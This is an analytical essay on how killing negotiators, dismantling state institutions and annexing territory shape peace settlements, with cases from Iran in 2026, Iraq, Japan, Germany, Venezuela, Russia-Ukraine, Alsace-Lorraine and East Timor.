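American officials feared that Israel would end these talks by killing the Iranian negotiators. Some officials told The New York Times that Washington had asked other governments in the region to warn Iran that Araghchi and Ghalibaf might be targets. They were describing what they believed Israel might have been planning. The Israeli embassy in Washington declined to comment.

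Iran also feared that Israel would attack its delegation to Islamabad. It sought American guarantees against an attack, through Pakistan and Qatar, and Pakistani fighter jets escorted the planes. On the way home, Iranian security officials told Ghalibaf's crew that Israel planned to attack the plane and that two Israeli fighters had entered Iranian airspace. The plane landed at Mashhad, in the north-east, and the delegation travelled about eight hours to Tehran by land. This account comes from Iranian officials and one of Ghalibaf's advisers. They had a reason to tell it, because hardliners at home were suspicious of the talks and the threat made the negotiators look brave.

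The United States and Israel had started the war with similar aims, and American intelligence had helped Israel find Khamenei. By April Washington wanted an agreement, while Israel still wanted the regime to fall. Israeli officials considered the June memorandum a disaster because it left the regime in power, did not seriously damage its missile programme or its allied armed groups, and could give it billions of dollars to rebuild. An Iranian who could help Washington by delivering such an agreement was therefore dangerous to Israel.

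A calculation shows why this puts the negotiator at risk. Suppose A and its ally C can each kill B's negotiator, and the killing has a military value of 5 to each. If the negotiator lives, there is an even chance of a settlement. A settlement would be worth 40 to A, because it wants the war over, and −10 to C, because it expects B to use the peace to rearm. Sparing the negotiator is therefore worth 0.5 × 40 = 20 to A, which is 15 more than the killing, but 0.5 × (−10) = −5 to C, which is 10 less.

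If C decides alone, it will strike. A can prevent this by giving C arms or other help worth between 10 and 15, or by threatening C with a loss greater than 10. A government fighting alongside an ally therefore can't keep an option open just by refraining from strikes itself. Washington had a great deal of influence over Israel, which depended on American weapons, but American officials still had Iran warned about Israel's intentions. They evidently doubted that asking Israel to refrain would be enough.

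### "We might have gone too far"

By October the talks had been stuck for months. Vance told Reuters on 5 October that the United States was in contact with President Masoud Pezeshkian and Araghchi, but that it was "not totally clear how their country makes decisions," according to The Jerusalem Post's *JD Vance*. The next day Trump called this his biggest problem. He said Iran's leaders were gone and so was "their second group of leaders," according to *Trump says nobody knows who is running Iran* (Slattery and Singh, 2026). At a rally in Ohio on 12 October, he told supporters, "We might have gone too far with the leaders," according to The Jerusalem Post's *US struggles to negotiate with Iran as leaders killed in strikes*.

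Attackers rarely admit this during a war, and the admission was embarrassing enough to be somewhat credible. But both men were campaigning for midterm elections three weeks away and had to explain an unpopular war and high fuel prices. Confusion in Tehran gave them a convenient reason for having no deal. Trump also told the rally that nobody wanted to be president of Iran, although Pezeshkian had held that office throughout the war.

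Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, rejected the complaint. He said American officials knew very well who their counterparts were, and he blamed the difficulty on Washington's "contradictory positions and mixed messaging" (Ammon News, *Trump says nobody knows who is running Iran*, 2026). American descriptions of Iran's leadership had changed. According to Stephen N R's *Iran's invisible leader*, American officials were saying in June that Mojtaba Khamenei was shaping Iran's decisions, so they were either too confident then or lost track of him over the summer.

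At the end of October Vance tried another route and wrote to Mohsen Rezaei, a former Guards commander who now held Larijani's old post. Xinhua's *Iran received Vance's letter, not responded yet* (2026) quotes a report that Vance was looking for enough common ground to persuade Trump not to order a short, intense attack. Ynet's *Deal or war?* (2026) reports that American intelligence considered Rezaei the key to winning Tehran's approval for a deal.

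### Who can talk and who can commit the state

Washington still had people to negotiate with after the killings. Iran had negotiators passing messages within a month of losing its supreme leader, agreed to a ceasefire within six weeks and signed the memorandum after 109 days. Its offices kept working after the people who held them were killed, as the research on regimes with strong institutions would predict. Iran's terms have also been consistent. On 22 September it gave Washington a seven-day plan for ending the war and reopening the strait, with seven conditions, and it was still insisting on seven demands in December.

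It was less clear who could make the Guards, the navy and the nuclear agency carry out an agreement. The loss of Ali Khamenei probably mattered more for this than the loss of any negotiator, because he could overrule all three.

| Person | Part in the talks | Evidence about their authority |
|---|---|---|
| Abbas Araghchi, foreign minister | Negotiator before and during the war | American officials doubted in March that he had the power to make a deal |
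| Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, speaker of parliament | Chief negotiator of the June memorandum | Strong ties to the Guards, but by December Americans were unsure whether he still led the team |
| Masoud Pezeshkian, president | In contact with Washington in October | Ranks below the supreme leader and seemed to have little part in war planning |
| Mojtaba Khamenei, supreme leader | None in public | Holds the highest office and has the Guards' pledge of obedience, but governs from hiding |
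| Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of the Supreme National Security Council | Received Vance's letter in October | American intelligence thought he could win Tehran's approval |

Mojtaba Khamenei has good reason to hide because Israel put him at the top of its target list when the war started. In September a newspaper linked to the Guards suggested that he might stay hidden, while Ghalibaf and Rezaei set out Iran's terms, according to AGSI's *With Mojtaba in Occultation, Qalibaf and Rezaei Articulate Iran’s Terms*. The threat of assassination can therefore weaken a negotiating counterpart even if no one carries it out. Foreign envoys can't meet the one person whose consent would settle the matter, and they have more difficulty checking whether an official speaks for him.

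Iran's record of compliance is consistent with either a divided or a united leadership. Its heavy missile attacks stopped in April and have not returned to their earlier scale, so somebody in Tehran can order the armed forces to hold back. But Washington accuses Iran of failing to reopen the strait as it had agreed, according to The Irish Times' *No progress in talks aimed at reviving interim Iran-US deal* (2026). That failure could mean that Ghalibaf and Araghchi promised something the Guards' navy refused to do, or that a united leadership chose to keep its best bargaining tool while the American blockade continued. Iran's steady list of demands doesn't settle the question, because repeating a demand requires no faction to give anything up. If Iran made a concession that required the Guards to give something up, and they carried it out, that would be much better evidence of unity.

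Analysts disagree about whether Larijani would have done better. The New York Times described him and Kharazi only as "potentially more pragmatic." Larijani helped pass the nuclear agreement as speaker of parliament in 2015, but the United States sanctioned him in January 2026 over the violent suppression of protests. Some analysts deny that he was a pragmatist. His position may matter more here than his opinions, because he could speak to foreign governments and was senior enough to argue for a deal inside the security establishment.

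Washington followed the same reasoning when it approached Rezaei, a hardliner who might be able to commit the state to an agreement. If he can, the killing of Larijani delayed a settlement by at least seven months but did not make one impossible. Azizi (2026), in *Tehran Games*, argues that Mojtaba Khamenei is consolidating power and that Rezaei's rise reflects the growing strength of hardliners close to him. If Azizi is right, Iran is regaining leaders who can keep an agreement but may demand more before they sign one. Israel's campaign has also failed to bring about the regime change it was meant to encourage, and The New York Times found that the Guards had tightened their control of the country.

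### The other obstacles to a deal

Some causes of the deadlock are unrelated to the leaders' deaths. Iran and the United States disagreed about uranium enrichment while Ali Khamenei was alive, and Witkoff and Kushner had already reported that Iran's terms would not satisfy Washington. In October Vance asked for a "meaningful" cut in enrichment capacity. Al-Monitor's *US enrichment stance unclear as Vance urges 'meaningful' Iran cuts* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether he had dropped the earlier demand for no enrichment at all, so even a united Iranian leadership might not have known what the United States was asking it to accept.

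The June memorandum was part of the problem. Ben Ari (2026), in *The US-Iran battle of attrition*, blames the deadlock on a rush to publish it too early, and reports that White House officials knew the 60 days would pass without a final agreement. The memorandum left the two sides struggling over sanctions, the blockade and the strait. A Guards naval commander said in December that traffic through Hormuz had fallen from more than 3,600 vessels a month to five or six a day, a drop of about 95 percent, according to Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026). Vance had claimed in October that Iran was largely unable to stop energy exports. If both sides believe their blockades are working, each has a reason to wait for the other to give in.

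Iran also has little reason to trust an American promise. Israel attacked it in June 2025, and Israel and the United States attacked it in February 2026, each time during nuclear negotiations with Washington. "It was the Americans who bombed the negotiating table," Araghchi said on 6 December, as quoted in ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026). Kant warned about this loss of confidence, and killing Larijani and Kharazi during talks can only have deepened it. But the two attacks would have caused much of it even if every Iranian official had survived.

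Each government now wants the other to act first. Vance said the United States would not "trade words for actions," while Araghchi wants Washington either to meet Iran's seven demands or to take confidence-building steps, according to Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026). Exchanging visible steps could also make Washington's uncertainty about who decides in Tehran less of a problem, because if inspectors could watch Iran dilute its uranium, the Americans would not need to know who had given the order. But Iran has not let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations nuclear watchdog, into the bombed sites since the war of June 2025. In November the agency reported regular traffic at the tunnels in Isfahan where it believes Iran stores its enriched uranium, and asked for access as soon as possible.

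US interest in a deal has also wavered. On 8 November Trump told CNN that diplomacy might avert another round of heavy fighting. Salem (2026), in *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge*, called this Trump's clearest indication yet that it might. Four days later Trump wrote that the United States did not need a deal and told Vance to concentrate on crime and corruption in American cities.

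In early December the United States and Iran were still exchanging strikes, and the American blockade continued. Araghchi called the June memorandum an "available basis" for new talks. *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reports that Rezaei had acknowledged Vance's letter and described it as a sign of Iran's strength, but had not indicated whether Tehran had replied. Washington therefore still did not know whether Rezaei could commit the state.

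## What follows when state institutions are destroyed or kept

When Vance wrote to Rezaei in October 2026, the office Rezaei held still existed, although Israel had killed its previous occupant in March. In 2003 the United States overthrew Iraq's leader and dissolved the Iraqi army, then found that it needed one. A successor can take over a leader's office in a day, but replacing an army or a ministry means finding thousands of people who know the work and will follow orders. Iraq can be compared with Japan and Germany in 1945 and Venezuela in 2026, because outsiders removed or subdued the rulers of all four countries but left very different amounts of the state in place.

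### Two orders in Baghdad

Ten days before the invasion of Iraq, the United States planned to keep most of the Iraqi state. On 10 March 2003, officials proposed to President George W. Bush that the occupiers dismiss only the top 1 percent of the roughly two million members of Saddam Hussein's ruling Baath Party. Bush also agreed to keep the army, whose trucks, bases and engineers would be useful for reconstruction. According to *Orders of Disorder* (Graff, 2023), planners expected Iraqi soldiers to surrender in large groups, as they had in 1991, which would let the occupiers put them to work.

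The invasion undermined this plan. American aircraft dropped leaflets telling Iraqi soldiers not to fight. According to *Occupying Iraq* (Dobbins, 2009), the invading force had too few troops to hold prisoners, so it urged Iraqi soldiers to go home and threatened to treat anyone armed and in uniform as hostile. By 17 April the American command could find no organised Iraqi units, and looters were stripping the bases. The option of using the army had largely gone a month before its formal dissolution.

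In May 2003 Bush sent Paul Bremer, a former diplomat, to run Iraq as head of the Coalition Provisional Authority, the occupation government. Bremer's Order 1, *De-Ba'athification of Iraqi Society* (2003), dismissed everyone in the Ba'ath Party's top four ranks and barred them from public employment. It also removed lower-ranking members from the top three layers of management in ministries, state companies, universities and hospitals. A week later Order 2, *Dissolution of Entities* (2003), abolished the defence ministry, the armed services and the intelligence agencies. Bremer spared the interior ministry because it ran the police, the customs service and the sewer system.

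Estimates of the job losses differ widely. Bremer expected Order 1 to affect about 20,000 people, but Pfiffner (2010), in *US Blunders in Iraq*, puts the total at 85,000 to 100,000, including 40,000 schoolteachers. The occupation authority counted 12,000 dismissed teachers and school heads. Pfiffner also reports that the health ministry lost a third of its staff. The armed forces had about 385,000 members, and Bremer told Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld in June that Order 2 had left roughly 230,000 officers and sergeants unemployed.

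It is unclear who made the decisions behind Orders 1 and 2. Graff traces Order 1 to Rumsfeld's office and finds that Bremer's team completed Order 2 in Baghdad. Rumsfeld saw a final draft of Order 2 on 19 May, and Bush's National Security Council heard about it on 22 May. Nobody objected, but Secretary of State Colin Powell was away and several officials had received no warning. Pfiffner concludes that Vice President Dick Cheney was the most likely decision-maker. The government did not properly debate what it was giving up when it reversed two decisions that Bush had approved in March.

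Bremer maintains that there was no army left to disband. In ADST's oral history *De-Baathification and Dismantling the Iraqi Army* (2016), he adds that Saddam's officers had brutalised most of the soldiers, who did not want to return. His critics point to Colonel Paul Hughes, whose Iraqi contacts had registered 137,000 former soldiers by mid-May. Pfiffner says these men were applying to return to their posts, but Dobbins says they were applying for a $20 emergency payment. The list is therefore good evidence that the Americans could have reached a large part of the army, but weaker evidence that those soldiers would have served them.

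### Trying to undo the orders

In May 2003 the United States expected to cut its force in Iraq to as few as 30,000 soldiers by the end of the year. Bremer's staff planned a small new army to defend the borders, with 12,000 soldiers after one year and three divisions after two. By September the insurgency was growing, and Washington needed Iraqis to fight inside the country. Rumsfeld ordered all three divisions to be ready by September 2004, well ahead of the schedule set in June 2003, and the programme's cost rose from $173 million to just over $2.2 billion. American troops stayed until December 2011. In June 2014 much of the new army fled from Mosul before a far smaller force of Islamic State fighters, some of whose commanders had been officers under Saddam.

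Reinstating civilian officials was politically difficult. In 2003 Bremer handed the purge to an Iraqi commission led by Ahmad Chalabi, a returned exile, and the commission cancelled the exemptions that the Americans had granted. Bremer intervened in April 2004 to bring back teachers, and by June the authorities had cleared about 5,000 teachers and administrators to return. Many Shiite leaders took this as a favour to the Sunni Arab minority, from which Saddam had drawn most of his senior officers.

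The United States later included a law reinstating former Baathists among 18 benchmarks for Iraq's progress, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. JURIST's *Iraq bill allowing reinstatement of ex-Baath party members becomes law* (2008) reports that the law took effect in February 2008, almost five years after Order 1. Vice President Tariq al-Hashemi, a Sunni, objected that it would displace people hired since 2003 and force another 7,000 former Baathists out of the security forces. Bremer could dismiss officials by decree, but reversing the dismissals required the consent of parties and employees who had gained from them. *A Bitter Legacy* (2013), a study of the purge by the International Center for Transitional Justice, finds that the purge was still destabilising Iraqi politics at the 2010 elections.

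The orders were only one cause of the insurgency. Byman (2008), in *An Autopsy of the Iraq Debacle*, concludes that the orders and other mistakes, such as sending too few troops, made existing structural problems much worse. Hendrickson and Tucker think critics put too much weight on such mistakes, because the invasion had already broken the Iraqi state.

Bremer warned Rumsfeld on 19 May that leaving former soldiers without money could increase terrorism, but the occupation announced regular payments only on 23 June. Organised protests by former soldiers then stopped, and American military intelligence no longer listed former officers as a threat. The payments addressed one grievance quickly, but insurgents were by then offering young men $100 to kill an American soldier, and nobody knows how many of those who accepted had served in the old army.

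### Japan's emperor and ministries

Japan had about seven million men under arms in August 1945, roughly half of them overseas. The Allies had demanded that these forces surrender unconditionally. But when Japan asked about the throne, the United States replied that the emperor's authority would be "subject to" the Allied commander, which implied that there would still be an emperor.

Emperor Hirohito helped make Japan's surrender hold. He broke a deadlock among his senior ministers and military chiefs, then announced the decision in a radio broadcast on 15 August. He also sent princes of the imperial family to commanders in China, Manchuria and South-East Asia to confirm that the order was genuine. Large armies that had not lost their own campaigns laid down their weapons. A group of officers seized the palace grounds the night before the broadcast to prevent it, but they failed because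 senior generals refused to join them. Enforcing the surrender therefore required an intact chain of command as well as the emperor's agreement.

General Douglas MacArthur, the Allied commander, then governed through Japan's existing ministries. He abolished the Japanese armed forces as completely as Bremer later abolished Iraq's. But he kept the army and navy ministries running, under new names after several months, to bring the soldiers home and discharge them. Iraq had no such office after Order 2, and the occupation could not obtain a list of Iraqi soldiers until mid-June.

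In January 1946 MacArthur warned Washington that putting the emperor on trial might require a million troops and several hundred thousand administrators. He wanted to keep Hirohito and probably exaggerated. Even a quarter of his estimate would have been a large commitment of personnel to remove one man.

Keeping the ministries did not prevent reform. A new constitution in 1947 reduced the emperor to a symbol, and the occupation abolished the Home Ministry, which had controlled the police. The constitution also renounced armed forces, which the Americans soon regretted. When they sent their garrison to fight in Korea in 1950, MacArthur told Japan to create a 75,000-strong police reserve. The reserve grew into the Self-Defence Forces by 1954, and the constitution still restricts what they can do.

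### Germany's second state

West Germany is the strongest counterexample to the case for keeping institutions. The Allies arrested the last German government in May 1945 and took supreme authority in June. The country had no national government for four years, yet its western part became a rich and stable democracy. Bremer had this precedent in mind. In a passage from his memoirs quoted in War on the Rocks, he compares the removal of Baathist ideology with America's treatment of Nazism.

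The purge in Germany was also deeper than Iraq's. Dobbins reports that it affected 2.5 percent of the population in the American zone, compared with an intended 0.1 percent in Iraq. Pfiffner's higher count of dismissals is about 0.4 percent of Iraq's 25 million people, but even by that count the German purge was at least six times as large as a share of population. Dismissing many officials therefore does not always lead to an insurgency.

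The Allies committed far more resources to occupying Germany than the coalition did to Iraq in 2003. They began planning the occupation in 1943 and had beaten the German army in every part of the country. The United States alone had about 1.6 million soldiers there at the surrender, compared with about 150,000 in all of Iraq. West Germany later received about $1.4 billion under the Marshall Plan and at least as much in other American aid. The Allies also kept more of the German state than its formal abolition suggests. They appointed mayors within days of taking a town, and Bavaria had a state government by the end of May 1945.

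Rebuilding a state and an army in West Germany took ten years after Germany's surrender in 1945. West Germany formed a government in September 1949, and the occupation ended in May 1955. By 1950 the United States wanted German soldiers to help defend Western Europe against the Soviet Union, but the first volunteers did not join the new army until November 1955.

When the Allies abolished Germany's government in 1945, nobody was left to sign a peace treaty for the whole country, and the final settlement came only in 1990. The rivalry between the Soviet Union and the West might have divided Germany anyway, but Austria's experience suggests that a national government could have helped keep the country together. The same four powers occupied Austria, but they all recognised a single Austrian government in 1945, and the country regained its independence undivided ten years later. But Austria was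 also much smaller and less valuable than Germany, so each side had less reason to hold on to its part.

### Venezuela without Maduro

On 3 January 2026 American forces raided Caracas, captured President Nicolás Maduro and flew him to New York to face drug charges. They left his government in place. The vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, became acting president, and the ministries, courts and army kept working.

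Keeping Venezuela's state institutions gave Washington a government to deal with at once. By September the American energy secretary, Chris Wright, was in Caracas for the signing of oil agreements with Chevron and Eni (Guevara, 2026, *Delcy Rodríguez Comments on Potential Presidential Elections in Venezuela*). In Iraq, the occupiers were still trying to raise their first few brigades eight months after Order 2. The comparison makes the Venezuelan operation look better than it should, because Washington asked much less of Caracas than it had of Baghdad. An oil contract gives Venezuela's rulers money without requiring them to give up power.

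The US raid in Venezuela removed Maduro, who was accused of stealing the July 2024 election, but left in place the officials who had helped him keep power. This hurt Venezuelans who wanted a different government. The opposition had published tally sheets showing that its candidate, Edmundo González, had beaten Maduro by more than two to one. On the day of the raid, President Trump said the opposition leader, María Corina Machado, lacked the support and respect to govern.

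On 29 October Rodríguez promised elections under a "renewed" electoral authority but gave no date, according to MercoPress' *I am the right person* (2026). Semana's *Delcy Rodríguez promete elecciones en Venezuela* (2026) reports that she ruled out holding them soon. She also promised protections for protesters and a review of court cases, again without a timetable, according to Montero's *Delcy Rodríguez promete elecciones en Venezuela, pero no fija fecha*. Venezuela's constitution lets a vice-president stand in for an absent president for at most 180 days before the legislature must decide whether the absence is permanent. Rodríguez had by then served almost 300 days. La República's *El líder venezolano se compromete a celebrar elecciones mientras Machado ejerce presión* (2026) reports that Machado's return has increased the pressure for a vote.

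Rodríguez argues that only someone who knows the state from the inside can lead the transition. Iraq offers some support for that argument, but she also benefits from it more than anyone else. Outsiders who keep a state intact can reform it later only if they still have influence over it. MacArthur had an army in Japan when he abolished the Home Ministry. Washington has to rely on sanctions, oil money and the threat of another raid, while Rodríguez can appoint more loyalists each month she stays in office.

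| Case | What outsiders removed | What they later wanted | Time to replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 2003 | Army, intelligence agencies and senior party members in civilian posts | Soldiers to fight an insurgency, and Sunni officials back at work | Years for a usable army, which partly collapsed in 2014, and almost five years for a reinstatement law |
| Japan, 1945 | Armed forces and the emperor's political powers | A Japanese force to cover for troops sent to Korea | Four years from the request in 1950 |
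| Germany, 1945 | National government and armed forces | A West German state and army to help resist the Soviet Union | Four years for the government, ten for the first soldiers |
| Venezuela, 2026 | The president | Oil agreements, and possibly an elected government | Eight months or less for the agreements, no date for an election |

In all three countries where outsiders abolished the army, the outsiders wanted a new one within about five years, and in Iraq within four months. An attacker that plans to dissolve an army should therefore expect to need a replacement, even if it does not yet know why.

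### What happened after other imposed changes

Four cases chosen for their contrasts cannot show what usually happens. Monten and Downes, in *Forced to Be Free?* (2013), studied 70 twentieth-century cases of regime change imposed by outsiders. Even when the outsiders sponsored elections or other democratic reforms, democracy followed only where conditions already favoured it, meaning a developed economy, a fairly homogeneous society and earlier experience of representative government.

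Japan and Germany met these conditions much better than Iraq did, so their success is weak evidence that outsiders can dismantle a state and build a democracy in its place wherever they spend enough. According to a Belfer Center policy brief on the research, poor and weak states are the easiest to overthrow and the least likely to become democratic afterwards.

More than 40 percent of states that have regime change imposed on them have a civil war within ten years, according to Alexander Downes's essay *Regime Change Doesn't Work* (Bunk). Outsiders often overthrow governments that are already in trouble, so some of those wars might have happened without the intervention. *Catastrophic Success* (Downes 2023), which covers two centuries of cases, does find that imposed regime change makes civil war and the violent removal of later leaders more likely. It also finds that regime change does not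 reduce conflict between the intervening state and its target, much as Downes and Lindsey O'Rourke concluded in a 2016 article. The Cato Institute's *The More Things Change, the More They Stay the Same* draws on this research to argue that such operations rarely achieve their goals.

Downes argues that overthrowing a government can make its army disintegrate, which sends armed men home with a grievance, as in Iraq. Leaving the army intact avoids much of that danger. But Downes also argues that a leader whom outsiders install or tolerate must satisfy both them and the population, who usually want different things. That problem remains even when every ministry survives, and Rodríguez now faces it in Venezuela.

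Goran Peic and Dan Reiter studied civil wars from 1920 to 2004 and found that the risk rose when outsiders defeated a country in a war and then replaced its political institutions as well as its leader. Replacing only the leader had little effect. This fits the contrast between Iraq and Venezuela, though less than a year has passed since the operation in Venezuela and the research covers much longer periods. Avoiding civil war also doesn't mean that people are better governed, since a dictatorship can do so by suppressing its opponents.

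### The people who ran the old order

Preserving institutions usually means keeping the people who ran them in their jobs, and those people's victims may find that intolerable. Dobbins considers the purge of Baathists the most popular thing the occupation did in Iraq. In a poll published in August 2003, 94.6 percent of Iraqis wanted Baathists removed from office, but that included 67.2 percent who wanted some removed and only 27.4 percent who wanted all of them removed. A narrower purge might have satisfied most of the public, although Shiite politicians were pressing Bremer to go further.

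Members of the wartime leadership kept or regained high office in Japan, where the Allies left the state in place. The Allies never tried Emperor Hirohito, in whose name Japan had fought the war. Nobusuke Kishi, a wartime cabinet minister whom the Americans held for three years as a suspected war criminal, became prime minister in 1957. Officials of the old regime also returned to high office in Germany, even though the Allies had abolished the state. Hans Globke, who had co-written a legal commentary on the Nazi race laws, ran the West German chancellor's office from 1953 to 1963. A new government needs people who can draft laws and collect taxes, and after a long dictatorship most of those people have worked for the old regime.

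The ICTJ study recommends judging officials by what they did rather than by their rank, with clear criteria and a right to a fair process. This would keep an institution running while removing those who committed abuses, but it takes time and good records. An attacker that wants this option has to protect personnel files and payrolls from its own bombs and from looters. Order 2 required Iraqis to preserve the records of the bodies it dissolved, but looters had already been in Baghdad's ministries for weeks.

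## How annexation and atrocity limit the terms later governments can accept

Annexation and atrocity can leave two governments unable to reach a deal, even when both remain in office with their armies and ministries intact, because signing one would damage their leaders politically.

In the earlier example of a disputed province, the bargaining range gave A between 0.5 and 0.7 of the province. Now suppose A's army holds 0.6 of the province and A's parliament annexes 0.75 of it. If A's leaders face a political penalty worth 0.15 for signing away any annexed land, they will accept only a share above 0.65, and the range shrinks to between 0.65 and 0.7. If B's leaders also face a penalty worth 0.1 for recognising the annexation, they will accept only deals that leave A with less than 0.6. The two sides then have no settlement they can both accept, even though neither army has moved.

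On these numbers, a ceasefire that does not require B to recognise the annexation would remove B's penalty and make settlements between 0.65 and 0.7 possible again.

### How captured land becomes hard to return

Once a government annexes captured land, returning it usually takes a vote in parliament or a change to the constitution, and opponents can try to block either.

After a state annexes land, officials, soldiers' families and investors move in. Residents who reject the new state leave, or take its passport to keep their jobs and pensions. A later government that wants to return the land must abandon its own citizens there or move them. The annexing state also uses school maps and public holidays to teach people that the land was always theirs. The state that lost the land usually refuses to recognise the annexation. Its refusal can keep the legal question open for decades, but it also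 gives the annexing government a reason to settle more people there and make its control look permanent.

The political scientist Ron Hassner argues in *The Path to Intractability* (2006) that territorial disputes become harder to resolve as they age. People come to see the land as a single whole with exact borders, and they stop believing that money or other land could replace it. Roads, settlements and national myths help produce this change. Politicians can then no longer defend dividing the territory, even if a division is still physically possible.

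Stacie Goddard's *Uncommon Ground* (2006) examines how leaders justify their territorial claims. A leader who has won supporters by calling a city the nation's birthplace has denied that the other side could have any rightful claim, and will struggle to defend a compromise at home. By contrast, a leader who wants the city for its harbour can later accept shipping rights. Goddard's later book applies this argument to Jerusalem and Northern Ireland.

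If Hassner is right, a government that might want to trade captured land should do so early, although by Goddard's account it can lose that option in one speech.

### Russia's claim to land it did not hold

On 30 September 2022, seven months after invading Ukraine, President Vladimir Putin declared that Russia had annexed the regions of Donetsk, Luhansk, Zaporizhzhia and Kherson. His army held nearly all of Luhansk but only about 60 percent of Donetsk, and it had never taken the city of Zaporizhzhia. Ukrainian troops recaptured the town of Lyman, in Donetsk, the next day. In November they retook the city of Kherson, the only regional capital that Russia had captured since February. Under Russian law, Kherson was still part of Russia, as were towns in the four regions that Russian soldiers had never entered.

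Russia's claim to the territory brought it under a ban that Putin had added to the constitution in 2020, which forbids actions aimed at giving up Russian territory and public calls for such actions. A Russian minister who publicly proposes returning Kherson therefore risks prison as well as being called a traitor.

Russia's constitutional ban on ceding territory exempts the drawing and marking of borders with neighbouring states, and the Kremlin's spokesman said days after the annexation that the borders of Kherson and Zaporizhzhia were not yet settled. Parliament can also change this part of the constitution if two-thirds of the regional legislatures agree. Putin pushed through a large package of amendments in under six months in 2020, so the ban is a small obstacle for him, but it would be a larger one for a weak successor, who might need peace more.

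Ukraine responded with its own restriction on 4 October 2022, when President Volodymyr Zelensky signed a decree enacting his security council's decision that negotiations with Putin were impossible. Zelensky later said he had wanted to stop other Ukrainians from negotiating behind his back, and in May 2025 he travelled to Turkey and offered to meet Putin there. The constitution limits Ukraine's leaders much more than the decree does. Only a national referendum can approve a change to the country's territory, and parliament cannot amend the constitution under martial law. To cede land legally, a Ukrainian president would need the fighting to stop first and could still lose the referendum.

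Russia's terms before and after it annexed four Ukrainian regions in September 2022 give some idea of what the annexation changed. In March 2022, according to *Documents from the 2022 Russia-Ukraine Ceasefire Consultations* (Yamazoe, 2025), Russian negotiators dropped their demand that Ukraine recognise Crimea as Russian and the two "people's republics" in the east as independent. They also provisionally accepted a clause under which the two countries would discuss Crimea's status for at least ten years. Russia had annexed Crimea in 2014, and its constitution already banned ceding territory, but neither stopped the negotiators from provisionally accepting this clause. In June 2024 Putin demanded that Ukraine leave all four regions and that international agreements recognise them as Russian.

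The annexation probably explains part of this hardening, but Russia's military position had also improved. Its forces were retreating from Kyiv in March 2022 and advancing in 2024. Putin has since softened his demands. Reuters reported in August 2025 that he would stop at the front line in Kherson and Zaporizhzhia if Ukraine gave up the rest of Donetsk and Luhansk. Russia's constitution still claimed all four regions in full, so Putin evidently thinks he can work around it.

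### The rest of Donetsk

By November 2026 the territorial dispute centred on the part of Donbas (the Donetsk and Luhansk regions) that Ukraine still held. Russia arrived at talks in Abu Dhabi on 10 November still demanding the rest of Donetsk, according to Zoria's *Day one in Abu Dhabi* (2026). This land covers about 5,200 square kilometres, and Russia had failed to capture it in almost five years of fighting, according to The Moscow Times' *Украина отвергла предложение Трампа о пересмотре границ Донбасса* (2026). It is less than 1 percent of Ukraine.

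American negotiators have tried to find terms that neither side would have to call a surrender. A plan reported in October would make Donbas a demilitarised zone. Ukraine would drop its bid to join NATO in return for investment and membership of the European Union, and Russia would get sanctions relief, according to Meduza's *The U.S. proposes a demilitarized zone in Donbas* (2026). Kyiv refused to give up territory, and Putin insisted that the land had always been Russian.

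The Moscow Times reports that the United States also proposed redrawing the boundaries of the Donetsk and Luhansk regions, and that Ukraine rejected this too. The idea makes sense in Hassner's terms. Putin claimed all of Donetsk, so he appears to have failed while part of it remains Ukrainian. If the regional boundary followed the front line, he could say he held the whole region without taking more land. But Ukraine would have to change its own regional boundaries to suit an invader, and its leaders would suffer politically for that even if no troops moved.

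The Russian and Ukrainian delegations in Abu Dhabi disagreed about where the front line was. Zelensky said that Russia had claimed to hold land in Donbas that Ukraine controlled, and that the Americans had confirmed Ukraine's account (Vivdych, *Russia claimed in Abu Dhabi to hold Donbas land Ukraine controls*, 2026). The delegations did agree to a large prisoner exchange. Davyd Arakhamia, who led Ukraine's delegation in 2022 and took part again in Abu Dhabi, thought a settlement was possible before the end of the year (Meduza, *Ukrainian negotiator says peace talks with Russia could produce a deal*, 2026).

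By early December nobody had set a date for another round of talks. Fenbert reported in *Officials from Europe, Ukraine, US meet to align positions* (2026) that Britain and France accused Russia of stalling, and that an American senator who had heard the US envoys in private concluded that they had no plan. European governments have proposed separate working groups on territory, ceasefire monitoring, security guarantees for Ukraine and the future of European security, as Nowakowsky reported in *Europe outlines framework for Russia peace talks, develops sanctions 'snapback' mechanism* (2026). Separate groups would let talks on the other subjects advance while those on territory are stuck, but they would help end the war only if Russia agreed to stop fighting before it got the land it wants.

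Ukraine also has reason to doubt that the rest of Donetsk would satisfy Putin. NV's *Putin uses fabricated historical claims to justify territorial ambitions beyond Donbas* (2026) reports that the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, judged in October that he was still seeking land far beyond the region and using false historical claims to justify it. If so, the dispute over 5,200 square kilometres is partly a commitment problem, since Ukraine would give up defended ground to a government it expects to attack again.

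### Two annexations that ended

Germany annexed Alsace and part of Lorraine in 1871 and held them for 47 years. About one in ten residents formally chose to remain French, although many of them never left. Bismarck had spared Austria's territory in 1866, and Austria became Germany's ally in 1879. France, by contrast, had allied with Russia against Germany by 1894. Few French politicians at the end of the century would have started a war to recover the two provinces, but none could openly renounce them.

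The annexation of Alsace-Lorraine limited Germany's choices as well. In October 1917, after three years of war, Foreign Minister Richard von Kühlmann told the German parliament that Germany would never make concessions over the provinces. A German government that wanted a separate peace with France therefore had little to offer. France recovered the provinces only when Germany collapsed a year later, and then expelled many of the Germans who had settled there.

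Indonesia gave up East Timor without losing a war. It invaded the former Portuguese colony in December 1975 and made it a province in July 1976. At least 100,000 people died from violence, hunger and illness during the occupation. President Suharto, who had ordered the invasion, fell in May 1998. His successor, B. J. Habibie, announced in January 1999 that the East Timorese could choose independence. That August, 78.5 percent voted to leave. Militias backed by the Indonesian army then killed more than 1,000 people and burned much of the territory before an Australian-led force arrived. Indonesia's highest assembly revoked the annexation in October.

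East Timor's legal status had remained unresolved for 23 years because the United Nations never accepted the annexation and Portugal never dropped its claim. Habibie had not staked his reputation on the invasion, and the Asian financial crisis had left Indonesia dependent on foreign loans. The territory was also a minor part of Indonesia's national story, since the country's founders had claimed the former Dutch colonies and East Timor had been Portuguese. Indonesia's experience counts against a strict reading of Hassner, in which delay always makes territory harder to return.

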